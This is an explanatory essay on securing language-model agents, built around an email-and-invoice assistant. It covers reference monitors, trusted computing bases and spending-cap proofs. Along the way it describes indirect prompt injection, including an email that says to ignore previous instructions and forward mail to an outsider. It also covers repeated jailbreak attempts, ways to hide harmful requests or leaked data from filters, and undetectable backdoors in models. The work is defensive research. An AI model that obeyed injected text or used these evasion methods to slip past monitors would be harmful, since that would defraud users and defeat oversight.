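# Verifying security guarantees in systems that rely on language models

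## Trusted computing bases, reference monitors and language-model agents

Security engineering means building systems that stay dependable despite malice, as well as error and bad luck. Its strongest results come from one old method, which is to put everything the security rules depend on into a few small parts and examine those parts until there is good reason to rely on them. The designer then assumes nothing about the rest of the system, which may be large, buggy or hostile.

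Many programs now hand some of their decisions to a language model, a statistical system that continues text. For example, an office assistant program might read a person's email, answer some of it and pay the invoices that arrive there. The old method fits such programs badly because the model's output is partly random, nobody can write down in full what it should be, and text hidden in an email can change it. But the program around the model is ordinary software, and a good deal about it can still be proved, though how much depends on the claim.

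### Policies, threat models and trusted parts

A security claim needs a policy, which states the goal, and a threat model, which sets out what the attacker can and cannot do. Ross Anderson's *What Is Security Engineering?* (2020) defines a policy as a succinct statement of a system's protection strategy. In its banking example, credits and debits must balance in every transaction, and two managers must authorise anything over $1,000,000. The lecture notes in MIT CSAIL's *Introduction* give an example threat model in which the attacker can guess passwords but cannot physically grab the file server. They advise designers, when in doubt, to assume that the attacker can do something. A system is secure only relative to its policy and threat model. Two dishonest managers could rob the bank without breaking its policy, and improving the mechanism that enforces the policy would not prevent this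 because the fault is in the policy itself.

The trusted computing base (TCB) of a system is the set of all parts whose failure can break its security policy. Ross Anderson follows the usage of the US National Security Agency, in which a trusted component is one whose failure can break the policy and a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. In his example, an agency employee who sells key material to a foreign diplomat is trusted but not trustworthy. Gollmann (2006), in *Why Trust is Bad for Security*, remarks that a TCB requires trust rather than guaranteeing it, and recalls that in the 1980s a component counted as trustworthy if it came with evidence that it would not fail. This second definition is more useful to an engineer, who can't observe that a part will never fail but can have a reason to expect that it won't.

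Which parts of a system belong to the TCB depends on the policy. If the policy is that the office assistant must never pay more than $1,000 without the user's confirmation, the TCB includes the code that compares the amount with the limit, the confirmation screen, the operating system and the store that holds the bank password. The language model is outside the TCB because none of its outputs can bypass the comparison. If the policy is instead to "pay only for goods the user really ordered", and the model decides which invoices those are, then the model is also in the TCB, even if the code is unchanged.

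Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) define the TCB differently in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, as a component or assumption that the attacker cannot influence. They also observe that the model has become a central part of the TCB in many AI systems. Taken literally, their definition would exclude any model that reads an attacker's mail. The older definition avoids this conflict, since the model is in the TCB because the policy depends on it, whether or not the model deserves that trust.

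### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and many of them would write their own programs. The report it commissioned, James Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), treated a malicious user with legitimate access as the main threat. Keeping outsiders out does not stop such a user, so the defence has to operate where programs run.

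The report's answer was the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to reach data, a device or another program, a single mechanism compares the attempt with a list of the kinds of access that the program's user may have. One can picture the list as a matrix with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might reach, and entries such as "read" or "write". Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism:

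- It must be tamper proof.
- It must always be invoked.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness can be assured.

Each requirement supplies a step of a proof. Let *x* be any action that takes effect. Because the monitor is always invoked, *x* can have taken effect only if the monitor allowed it. Because the monitor is small, an analyst can go through its code and establish, for every conceivable *x*, that it allows *x* only if *x* satisfies the policy. And because nobody can tamper with it, the code that ran and the list it consulted are the same ones the analyst examined. So:

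*x* takes effect ⟹ the monitor allowed *x* ⟹ *x* satisfies the policy.

If the policy concerns a running total, such as a monthly spending limit, the monitor must also remember earlier actions, but the argument has the same structure. Most importantly for language models, the argument does not depend on the program that requested *x*. The conclusion holds even if an attacker wrote that program or it chooses its requests at random.

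Anderson showed how an existing system, the Honeywell 635 running GCOS III, failed. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitoring. But the operating system handled essential jobs such as input and output for users, and most of it ran with the register's check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself is counted as the monitor, it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Anderson considered the number of successful test break-ins sufficient evidence that the system was open to tampering.

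In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), Anderson equates "small enough" with being capable of proof, so it has little to do with a fixed number of lines. Before anyone certified a system, he also wanted a proof that the abstract design is secure and a separate demonstration that the implementation corresponds to the design. Any proof about a reference monitor assumes that the system has identified its users correctly, that the hardware works, and that someone protects the building and the communication lines.

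### The agent loop

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Write *h* for the conversation so far and *r* for a response. The model is then a conditional distribution *p*(*r* | *h*). It works through the response one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, so that for a response *r* = *r*₁…*r*ₙ

*p*(*r* | *h*) = *p*(*r*₁ | *h*) · *p*(*r*₂ | *h*, *r*₁) · … · *p*(*r*ₙ | *h*, *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ₋₁).

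The surrounding software draws one response from this distribution. Two runs on the same conversation can therefore give different answers.

A model on its own only produces text. An agent is a program that calls a model in a loop and carries out the model's tool calls, which are requests to run functions, such as sending an email. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop as follows.

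1. The program opens a conversation with a system message, which holds the developer's general instructions, and a user message, which holds the task.
2. It sends the whole conversation to the model, together with a description of each available tool and its parameters.
3. It reads the response. This is a string of tokens in every case, but a fixed format lets the program tell an ordinary reply from a tool call and extract the function's name and arguments.
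4. If the response is an ordinary reply, the program shows it to the user and stops. If it is a tool call, the program runs the function, or declines to.
5. It appends the call and its result to the conversation and returns to step 2.

In round *t*, the loop draws *r*ₜ from *p*(· | *h*ₜ), obtains a result *s*ₜ from the tool, and sets *h*ₜ₊₁ = (*h*ₜ, *r*ₜ, *s*ₜ). Costa and colleagues treat the model as a function that gives one answer per conversation, whereas drawing from *p* makes the answer random. They also separate the loop from the planner, the part that decides at each round whether to query the model, call a tool or finish. Their most basic planner makes every call the model requests.

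A reference monitor fits naturally at step 4, because the model can only request actions and the program carries them out. The difficulty is ensuring that the check is always invoked. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) argue in *KAIROS* that a check on tool calls covers only the tools that the agent declares. If one of those tools lets the agent write and run a script, the script's own file and network operations bypass the check. Complete mediation, the requirement that every security-relevant action pass through the check, then rests on an assumption about how the agent was deployed. The KAIROS monitor addresses this by running the whole agent inside a virtual machine and mediating at the machine's edge, where both tool calls and scripts appear as file and network operations. A check at step 4 is enough for an assistant that has a few fixed tools and cannot run code.

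### Prompt injection

Step 5 makes the loop vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in data the model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. The tool's result goes into the same conversation as the user's instructions, the program turns that conversation into a single string, and the model's next response depends on all of it.

In a direct injection, the attacker writes the user message. For example, a customer might tell a shop's chatbot that the developer's rules no longer apply and that a full refund is due. This is an attack only if the user and the system's operator have different interests. Costa and colleagues exclude direct injection by treating user messages as trusted. Hempel and colleagues also exclude it, but note that it could be included by separating the roles of user and operator.

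An indirect injection arrives through a tool. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails contains an instruction to ignore previous instructions and forward the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. The user's request enters at step 1 of the loop and is harmless. The model correctly proposes a search of the mailbox, and the program runs the search and appends the results, which include the attacker's instruction. At the next query, the model draws its response from a distribution that now depends on that instruction, and with some probability the response is a call that sends the message to the attacker. A basic planner makes the call. The attack requires no software bug or stolen password. Security engineers call an agent in this position a confused deputy, meaning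 a program that uses its own legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority.

Christodorescu and colleagues explain that a model that ignored all instructions in data would be too limited as an agent. An agent has to change its behaviour when it reads a tool's documentation in order to use the tool. An agent asked to summarise a report on a software fault may find that the fault depends on another one, and sensibly summarise both. They distinguish such adjustments from attacks by where the text came from and how far it changes the task. A model receives only a string, so some defences have the surrounding program label each piece of data with its origin.

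### An assistant that reads email and pays invoices

The office assistant shows all of this at a manageable size. It works for one user in a small company and has three tools.

| Tool | Effect | What an attacker can gain |
|---|---|---|
| Read email | Returns messages that match a search | A way to put text in front of the model |
| Send email | Sends a message under the user's name | The contents of the mailbox, or a forged message that colleagues will believe |
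| Pay invoice | Transfers an amount to a bank account | Money |

The assets are the confidentiality of the mailbox, the money in the account and the user's good name. An attacker controls every field of an email he sends, including the display name, subject, body and attachments, and therefore the amount and account number on any invoice in it. He cannot write the user's requests, the system message, the tool descriptions, the program's code or the company's list of approved suppliers. A colleague may forward a stranger's text in good faith, and an attacker may have taken over a colleague's account, so a cautious designer assumes that an attacker could have written anything in the mailbox. As in the threat model of Costa and colleagues, the attacker cannot watch the exchange between program and model, but he does see some effects of tool calls, most obviously mail sent to his address and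 money paid into his account.

Hempel and colleagues list four things an attacker may want from an agent, and each has a counterpart here. The attacker may want the agent to send out sensitive data. He may want it to put a value he chose in a place that matters, such as his account number on a real supplier's invoice. He may want it to do something nobody requested, such as pay for an order that never existed. Or he may want it to leave something that affects later sessions, such as an email the assistant will find again next month.

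A reasonable policy for the assistant has three rules. It may send mail only to recipients the user has approved. It may pay only accounts on the supplier list. Before any payment above $1,000, the user must confirm it on a screen generated directly from the call's arguments. A short piece of code at step 4 can check all three rules, but not whether an approved supplier's invoice for $900 is for something the user bought.

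### Three kinds of assurance

Claims about such a system come in three strengths. A universal guarantee is a property proved to hold for every possible output of the model. A conditional guarantee is a property proved to hold if a named judgement by the model is correct. A measured rate is a failure frequency that testers estimate from trials, and it is valid for inputs like those they tried.

A reference monitor can provide a universal guarantee that the assistant pays only accounts on the supplier list. The proof is the same as for a program that might act at random, with the model in that program's place. Lecture slides from Princeton recommend treating even well-meaning ordinary programs as malicious, because this allows strong guarantees and also covers programs that merely have bugs. A guarantee that the assistant pays only for goods the user ordered is at best conditional on the model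 matching invoices to orders correctly, and how often it fails to do so has to be measured.

KAIROS combines both ends of this range. Its designers guarantee that every effect of the agent passes through the monitor, that none becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and that nobody outside ever observes an effect the monitor refused. They claim this even for a fully adversarial agent, provided that the isolation layer, the monitor and the host machine are sound, that there is no other channel to the outside, and that the company supplying the model does not collude with the attacker. The guarantee does not cover whether the monitor releases the right effects. A written policy settles most cases, and a language model or a human settles the rest. Hempel and colleagues do not assume that these decisions are correct, so they measured how well the defence works. On AgentDojo, a set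 of agent tasks with planted injections, attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time without the defence and 2.7% with it. A strict version that refused everything the written policy could not settle was no less secure, within the noise of the test, but it completed only 42.7% of the harmless tasks, against 85.1% with the extra judgement. This difference explains why most designers keep a judge that can make mistakes.

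A figure such as 2.7% needs careful reading because failures under attack can be highly correlated, which makes their probabilities hard to reason about. Even a single failure may be one too many, according to the same MIT OpenCourseWare course notes (2018) that warn about correlation. An attacker who finds one email that works can send it to every customer of the same assistant. Anderson had a low opinion of test results for a related reason. He wrote in 1972 that when a team of hired attackers fails to break into a system, one can say only that its security is unknown, and he added that no such team was yet known to have failed.

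## Why a language model does not fit the usual argument for a trusted component

The argument for a reference monitor depends on someone examining a small component and establishing what it does on every input. If the office assistant's policy is to pay only for goods the user really ordered, the model is in the TCB, and someone would have to establish the same for the model, which nobody knows how to do. Of the properties that make this difficult, randomness is the easiest to handle, although it is the one usually given as the explanation.

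### The probabilistic trusted computing base

A processor can mark a region of memory with a no-execute bit, and it then always refuses to run anything in that region as instructions. An attacker who gets machine code into a program's data therefore cannot simply run it there. Christodorescu and colleagues ask how much protection a memory defence would give if the bit worked only some of the time, and they claim that agents are in this position. They call this a probabilistic TCB.

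Christodorescu and colleagues give three reasons why a language model undermines the usual guarantees. First, if a monitor correctly refuses unauthorised requests 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the other 1%. Second, engineers can formally verify some ordinary software, but they cannot prove that a language model will always enforce a policy. Third, a model computes with continuous quantities, so attackers can use optimisation methods to find inputs that look harmless but cause a violation. Christodorescu and colleagues think that building provable defences on a language model is "perhaps impossible". They are pessimistic partly because they assume an attacker with unlimited computing power, who could also defeat most of the encryption in use today.

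They suggest correcting the model with deterministic outside information. SkillFence, for example, uses a person's browsing history and installed apps to catch a voice assistant's misunderstandings.

Other designers say that the model is not in the TCB. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) puts the policy engine, the sandbox controls and the audit log inside the TCB and leaves the model outside. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) does much the same, with a short list of parts that must not depend on a model. But *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, counts the model's weights and system prompt as part of the TCB. Much of this disagreement disappears once somebody specifies the policy, because what belongs in the TCB depends on it. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* comes close to saying this when it concedes that some of its policies may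 rely on a statistical classifier to decide how sensitive a document is. Its deterministic enforcement then covers only what happens after the classification.

### Four properties that people run together

A language model differs from a no-execute bit in four ways:

- Its output is random.
- It has no complete specification.
- It may follow instructions that it finds in data.
- An attacker can search for inputs on which it goes wrong.

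Other components have some of these properties without the rest, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

Randomness enters only when the surrounding program samples a token from the model's distribution. If the program always chose the most likely token, this property would disappear but the other three would remain.

The lack of a specification matters because a proof needs a precise statement to prove. "Accept *n* only if *n* is prime" is such a statement, but nobody can write down what "Approve the invoice only if the user ordered the goods" requires for every possible email, order history and phone call. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa and Kohno, 2026) offers a partial substitute. It borrows the security game from cryptography, in which an attacker wins by making the system do something forbidden, and separately defines how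 well an agent works without an attacker and how well it holds up against one. These definitions make the claim precise, but someone still has to specify which actions are forbidden.

Following instructions in data doesn't require randomness either. A command interpreter has an exact specification, and it runs whatever text reaches it. Operating systems limit the risk of data being run as code by making memory either writable or executable, but never both. A language model has no equivalent protection, because it converts both instructions and data into vectors in the same space. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims to prove that prompt injection cannot be perfectly prevented in such models, and compares them to computers that keep code and data in one memory. The claim applies only to architectures without an enforced separation,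 which computers eventually gained with the no-execute bit.

Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not prevent every attack. As Christodorescu and colleagues point out, an attacker can fill a tool's description with misleading examples of its use, and the model may copy them into its calls without following any instruction. An email that gives a false account number for a real supplier also contains no instruction, but a model that relies on it will propose the wrong payment.

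The attacker's ability to search matters most for the value of an error rate, and a comparison with a well-understood random algorithm shows why.

### The defender's coins and the attacker's input

Cryptographic software needs large prime numbers, and it commonly checks whether a number is prime with the Miller–Rabin test, which is randomized and can be wrong. To test an odd number *n*, the software writes *n* − 1 as 2ᵉ·*d* with *d* odd, and picks a random number *a*, called a base, between 1 and *n* − 1. If *n* is prime, either *a*ᵈ leaves remainder 1 when divided by *n*, or one of *a*ᵈ, *a*²ᵈ, *a*⁴ᵈ and so on, squaring up to *e* − 1 times, leaves remainder *n* − 1. If neither happens, *n* is certainly composite.

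Some composite numbers pass for some bases. For example, 91 = 7 × 13, and here *n* − 1 = 2 × 45. Base 3 shows that 91 is composite, since 3⁴⁵ leaves remainder 27, but base 10 does not, since 10⁴⁵ leaves remainder 90. In total, 18 of the 90 possible bases fail to show that 91 is composite. By a theorem of Monier and Rabin, at most a quarter of the bases fail for any odd composite number except 9. A composite number therefore passes for *k* independent random bases with probability at most 4⁻ᵏ, which is 2⁻⁸⁰ for 40 bases.

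The bound holds for every composite number, including one that an attacker has spent years constructing. He chooses *n*, but the defender then draws the bases, and no choice of *n* makes more than a quarter of them bad. The error rate of a language model is a different sort of quantity:

- **Miller–Rabin:** for *every* composite *n*, Pr[*n* passes] ≤ 4⁻ᵏ, where the chance is over the defender's bases.
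- **A tested model:** the *average* over test emails *x* of Pr[the model errs on *x*] is about 0.01, where the inner chance is over the drawing of tokens.

An average error rate of 1% could mean that the model errs one time in a hundred on each email, or that it errs every time on one email in a hundred and never on the others. A tester who samples emails at random gets the same figure in both cases. In the second case, an attacker who finds one of those emails succeeds at the first attempt.

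Real agents show this kind of gap. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes agents that researchers had trained to resist injection. Off-the-shelf attacks on a public test set succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who kept rewriting their injections for about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks. The researchers had picked those 40 because simple attacks already worked on them against an unprotected model. A real attacker would also look for weak spots, but the choice means that the two figures differ in the tasks as well as the attacks.

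Primality testing went wrong when programmers confused the two kinds of bound. *Prime and Prejudice* (Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues, 2018) examined how cryptographic libraries test numbers that an attacker supplies. OpenSSL, a widely used library, documented a failure rate below 2⁻⁸⁰, but it chose the number of bases from a table calculated for random numbers, which are much easier to classify. The table lists fewer bases for longer numbers. Albrecht and colleagues constructed 2048-bit composites that OpenSSL accepted as prime with probability 1/16, the worst case for two bases.

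Another library, GNU GMP, drew its bases from a random number generator that always started in the same state, so the bases depended only on *n* and an attacker could work them out in advance. Albrecht and colleagues built a 1024-bit composite that GMP accepted every time with up to 15 bases, the minimum its developers recommended. Several libraries that drew bases from a fixed list of primes accepted crafted composites however many rounds they ran. All of these attacks worked because the bases were predictable. Deterministic tests such as the AKS primality test can be perfectly safe, but AKS comes with a proof that its answer is always right.

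The comparison with the no-execute bit needs qualification, because a bit that failed with probability 2⁻⁸⁰ on each attempt, using fresh randomness that the attacker could not predict, would serve almost as well as a perfect one. Engineers already accept cryptographic keys that somebody could guess by luck. A language model also uses fresh randomness, but no theorem limits its error probability on the worst email, which could be as high as 1.

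### Repetition and voting

A 1% error rate gives little protection against a persistent attacker, even on the most favorable reading, in which each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.01. The probability of at least one success in *m* attempts is 1 − 0.99ᵐ, which passes one half at 69 attempts and reaches 95% at about 300. Sending 300 emails costs almost nothing, and the attacker can spread them over 300 companies that use the same assistant. If each attempt instead succeeded with probability 2⁻⁸⁰, the probability of at least one success in 300 attempts would be roughly 2 in 10²².

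Published tests show success rates rising with the number of attempts, though more slowly than this formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time at one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If attempts were independent, the rates would be 38% within ten and 99% within a hundred. Newer models do better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes figures for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same test of 3.1% at one attempt and 20.0% within 15, compared with the 38% that independent attempts would give.

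One plausible reason for the shortfall is that scenarios differ in difficulty. If each attack on scenario *i* succeeds with probability *p*ᵢ, the average of 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ᵐ is never more than the formula's value for the average *p*, and is well below that value when a few scenarios are weak and the rest are strong. This offers the defender limited reassurance, because an attacker who can choose targets will choose the weak ones.

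A natural response is to add more checkers. Suppose three of them examine each proposed payment, each misses a fraudulent one with probability *p* = 0.01, and the majority decides. The majority is wrong if exactly two miss or all three do:

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 0.000297 + 0.000001 ≈ 0.03%.

The attacker now needs about 10,000 attempts for a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If all three checkers must approve, the chance that a single attempt succeeds falls to *p*³, or one in a million. However, if each checker wrongly refuses 1% of honest invoices, the three together would hold up about 3% of them.

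These figures assume the checkers' misses are independent. Suppose instead that half of each checker's misses come from emails that fool all three, and the other half are independent. The majority vote then misses about 0.51%, so the gain shrinks from a factor of 34 to a factor of two. If every miss is shared, there is no gain. Shared misses are likely when the checkers are copies of one model or learned from similar data, and an attacker who can search will look for emails that fool all three.

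Running the same checker several times on the same email is weaker still. Let *p*(*x*) be its chance of error on email *x*. If the runs are independent samples, adding more of them moves the error rate of a majority vote towards zero when *p*(*x*) is below one half and towards one when it is above. With *p*(*x*) = 0.6, the majority of three is wrong 65% of the time. Repetition works for Miller–Rabin because its error bound of one quarter per round holds for every input. For a language model, repetition mostly returns the model's most likely answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

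### Temperature zero, reproducible inference and attestation

A developer can remove the randomness by changing the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At zero, the program always takes the most likely token. Two runs may still differ slightly, because rounding errors depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and that order can change with the load on the server. Reproducible inference fixes the order too, so the same model and conversation give exactly the same answer.

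Attestation is a way to check which model ran. A protected area of a chip, called a trusted execution environment, computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, which can include the model's weights, and signs it with a key held in the hardware. A remote user can then compare the fingerprint with the expected one. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) survey this technology for agents in *When Agents Handle Secrets*. They judge several hardware mechanisms mature enough for targeted use, but found no established framework that combines them into end-to-end protection for agents in production.

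Together these measures can show that a particular response came from particular weights on a particular conversation, and let an investigator rerun it. A supplier cannot secretly substitute a cheaper model, the company can confirm that the weights in service are the ones that were tested, and after a bad payment it can replay what happened. In Anderson's terms, attestation helps meet the requirement that a trusted part be tamper proof, but not the requirement that it be small enough to analyse. If a malicious email leads the genuine model to propose a fraudulent payment, the attestation will correctly confirm that the genuine model proposed it.

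Making the output deterministic can even help the attacker, much as the fixed starting state did with GMP. An attacker with access to the same model can try emails on his own machine until one works. That email might succeed 30% of the time if the model's answers are random, but at temperature zero it succeeds every time the rest of the conversation matches. The attacker usually cannot see the whole conversation, which gives the defender some protection, but no known bound quantifies it.

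### What the impossibility results establish

Several papers prove that some kinds of defence cannot work in general. Their assumptions matter as much as their conclusions, because people repeat the results in broad forms that would seem to rule out things engineers can do.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, consider filters that judge a model's output by its meaning. Their argument starts from Rice's theorem, which concerns properties of what programs compute. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has that property. Models can write programs, so no filter can always tell whether a program in the output is harmful. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, where inputs and memory are finite. The theorem also allows a cautious filter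 that refuses every program it cannot show to be harmless, but such a filter would refuse many harmless programs too.

Their other proof does cover outputs of limited length. Suppose a filter allows a string *x* and forbids a string *y*. Some reversible transformation turns *y* into *x*. If the user told the model to apply that transformation and knows how to undo it, *x* conveys everything *y* would have. A filter that sees only *x* cannot rule this out. The same is true of every other allowed string, so the filter must either forbid all strings or allow all of them. The proof assumes that the recipient can decode the result and that the model can carry out any transformation it is given, which today's models do unreliably without a code interpreter.

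For the office assistant, this is a reason to distrust a rule such as "send no confidential information" if it is checked by reading the outgoing text. An injected instruction could make the model hide the mailbox's contents in a note about the weather. The rule that mail may go only to approved recipients is unaffected, because its check compares an address with a list and need not interpret the note. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, with access controls and monitoring of users.

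In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study filters that inspect the prompt before the model sees it. They assume that the filter runs much faster than the model, that harmless prompts vary a good deal, and that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are messages that are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to open, however clever the solver. Under these assumptions, they construct a model and a source of malicious prompts that no such filter can distinguish from harmless ones. Writing a prompt involves many arbitrary choices between words, and their construction uses those choices to hide a puzzle containing a harmful request in text that looks ordinary. The model has time to recover the puzzle, open it and follow the request, but the filter does not have time to open it.

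This proves that such a model exists. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the one they construct may behave in a contrived way, and the theorem does not imply that commercial models open time-lock puzzles. In a variant where the attacker and the model share a secret key, even a filter with much more computing time fails, but this requires a model that colludes with the attacker. They also prove a limit on output filters for a measure of harm that the filter cannot compute. They note that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to determine. An account number missing from the supplier list is such a case. Their conclusion that external filters cannot achieve safety therefore applies to filters that must judge harm from text, not to a monitor that enforces a computable rule on tool calls.

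*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using geometry. It proves that no wrapper that rewrites prompts before they reach a model can do all of the following: turn similar prompts into similar rewrites, leave safe prompts unchanged, and make every output safe. The proof relies on the first condition, known as continuity, which a checker does not need to meet. For example, a checker can block one payment and allow another that differs by a single digit.

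Another problem is that a model may contain a hidden backdoor, so knowing its weights may not reveal how it behaves. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The company can plant a backdoor that lets it use a secret key to get any application approved by changing the application's last few digits. In one construction, the classifier looks for a valid digital signature hidden in the input and changes its answer when it finds one. Without the key, nobody who can only query the classifier can feasibly find an input on which it differs from one without the backdoor, so the bank could not feasibly detect the backdoor by testing.

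In a stronger construction, the company runs the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers that start it off. Under standard assumptions about hard mathematical problems, no efficient method can then distinguish the result from an honestly trained classifier, even with all the weights and training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two simple kinds of classifier, one of them a network with a single hidden layer, and leave open whether it extends to other popular training methods. The outcome again depends on who chooses the random numbers, so one remedy they discuss is for the client to supply them and require a proof that the training ran correctly. Another is to add random noise to each input (randomized smoothing), which works only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are.

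*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) narrows the threat from an attacker who can only poison training data. It considers backdoors that enter a model solely through the labels on poisoned examples. Suppose a defender can inspect the model fully and has as many labelled examples as the attacker used, including inputs that do and do not set off the backdoor. The defender can run the attacker's own training procedure on those examples, and the result will recognise the trigger about as accurately as the backdoored model does. The attacker therefore cannot install a trigger that is too hard for this defender to learn. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, an easy secret trigger became easier to reconstruct as it became easier to install. With a cryptographically hard trigger, neither the attacker nor the defender did better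 than chance.

However, a defender who has never seen the backdoor fire has no examples to learn from. The proof also does not cover an attacker who sets the weights directly or controls the random numbers used in training. For the office assistant, that attacker would be the company that trained the model, and attestation would certify its backdoored weights as genuine.

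## Guarantees that hold whatever the model outputs

An engineer who cannot bound how often a component fails can choose a policy that does not depend on the failure rate. For the office assistant, the engineer can pick rules that ordinary code can enforce, then prove that they hold even if an attacker writes every word the model outputs. The model is then outside the trusted computing base (TCB). Real models rarely behave this badly, but the proof also covers a model with a backdoor that nobody could find by inspecting its weights.

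### The form of the theorem

These proofs treat the model as an adversarial oracle. In cryptography, an oracle is a box that answers questions without showing how it works, and an adversarial oracle is one whose answers an attacker chooses. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) assumes that an attacker can make the planner propose any operation, destination or argument, and it gives no authority to the planner's explanations.

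Let *M* be the model, *u* everything untrusted that the assistant reads, and *ω* the outcome of all the random draws. Together with the user's request, these determine the actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ that the program has carried out at any point. Let *P* be the set of action sequences that the policy permits. A universal guarantee then has the form:

for every *M*, every *u*, every *ω* and every *n*: (*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) ∈ *P*.

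The proof assumes that the monitor's code, the supplier list and the operating system are fixed and correct, so they belong to the TCB and "for every" does not cover them. Because the designer settles on the monitor first, the theorem covers every model and every email, including those an attacker devises after reading the monitor's source code. The policy is fixed too. If a language model wrote it, the theorem still holds for that policy, but the policy may be the wrong one.

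If a company replaces its model, it has to redo any measurements of the model's error rate, but the theorem still applies.

Not every policy can serve as *P*. A monitor that can only allow or refuse actions can enforce only safety properties. These are policies for which any violation occurs at some identifiable first action, which the monitor can refuse. "The assistant eventually answers every email" is not a safety property, because the assistant could always answer an outstanding email later. The monitor also cannot make the assistant answer by refusing its actions.

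### From proposal to effect

Zheng and Yang separate three events that are easy to confuse: the planner proposes an action, a control admits it, and something in the outside world changes. For the office assistant, the path from proposal to change could look like this:

1. The model produces a string that contains a tool call.
2. The program parses the string into a tool name and a fixed set of fields. If a field is missing, unknown or repeated, the program refuses the call.
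3. The monitor puts each value into a standard form, such as an amount in cents, and compares the result with the policy and with its own record of earlier actions.
4. If the action complies, the monitor records it and gives the tool the values it has just checked, not the model's original string.
5. If the action does not comply, the monitor tells the model so, and the loop continues.

Some designs check a whole program of actions before any of it runs, but the principle is the same.

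Parsing has to be strict because two programs may read the same string differently. Suppose a call gives the amount twice, first as $90 and then as $9,000. If the monitor uses the first figure and the payment service uses the second, the service pays $9,000 when the monitor approved only $90. Passing the service the checked values instead of the original string removes this risk.

A call that parses correctly may still lack permission. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, explains that a format check covers names and types, but not whether anyone with authority chose the values. The monitor in this design also requires a permission that covers one exact action and works once, so an attacker cannot use the approval for one payment to make a different payment or to repeat the same one.

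A hostile model can keep retrying after a refusal, which would eventually get a forbidden payment past a judge that errs 1% of the time. Retrying doesn't help against a correct deterministic check, because it applies the same test to every attempt.

### A supplier list and a monthly cap

Suppose the company keeps the rule that the assistant may pay only accounts on the supplier list, and adds a cap of $10,000 a month. Let *S* be the list, *C* the cap in cents, and *T* a running total that the monitor keeps and resets to zero each month. When the model proposes to pay *x* cents to account *b*, the monitor allows it only if

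*b* ∈ *S*, *x* is a positive whole number, and *T* + *x* ≤ *C*.

It then raises *T* by *x*, and only afterwards contacts the bank.

Let *D* be the amount the bank has actually paid out on this month's approvals. Then *D* ≤ *T* ≤ *C* at all times. This is true at the start of the month, when *D* and *T* are both zero. A refusal changes neither of them. An approval raises *T* by *x*, and the check has already ensured that the new total is at most *C*. *D* rises by *x* if the bank pays and stays the same if the bank declines. The inequality therefore still holds after every request. Every payment also goes to an account in *S*, since the monitor allows no others. The argument doesn't depend on where a request came from, so it holds for every *M*, *u* and *ω*.

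Small changes to the monitor would break this proof. If it accepted negative amounts, a "payment" of −$5,000 would lower *T* and allow another $5,000 in spending. If it could process two requests at once, it might check both against the same old total. With $9,500 already spent, two payments of $400 would each pass and together bring the total to $10,300. If the monitor raised *T* only after the bank confirmed a payment, it would never add a payment whose confirmation was lost.

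Lost confirmations also affect real designs. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for tool calls that can consult a running total of spending. Its log contains only the outcomes that tools report, so a rule such as "pay this invoice only once" can fail when a payment succeeds but the tool doesn't clearly report it. According to the paper, enforcing such rules requires either checking the log against what really happened or giving each action a unique reference that lets the receiving service recognise a repeat.

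*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) sets budgets for computing resources, such as the number of model calls or the volume of data, and reserves the maximum before an operation starts. If the outcome remains unclear and no better measurement exists, it counts the full reservation as used and does not automatically repeat the operation. Applied to payments, this approach might use up the spending cap on transfers that never happened, but it would not let spending exceed the cap.

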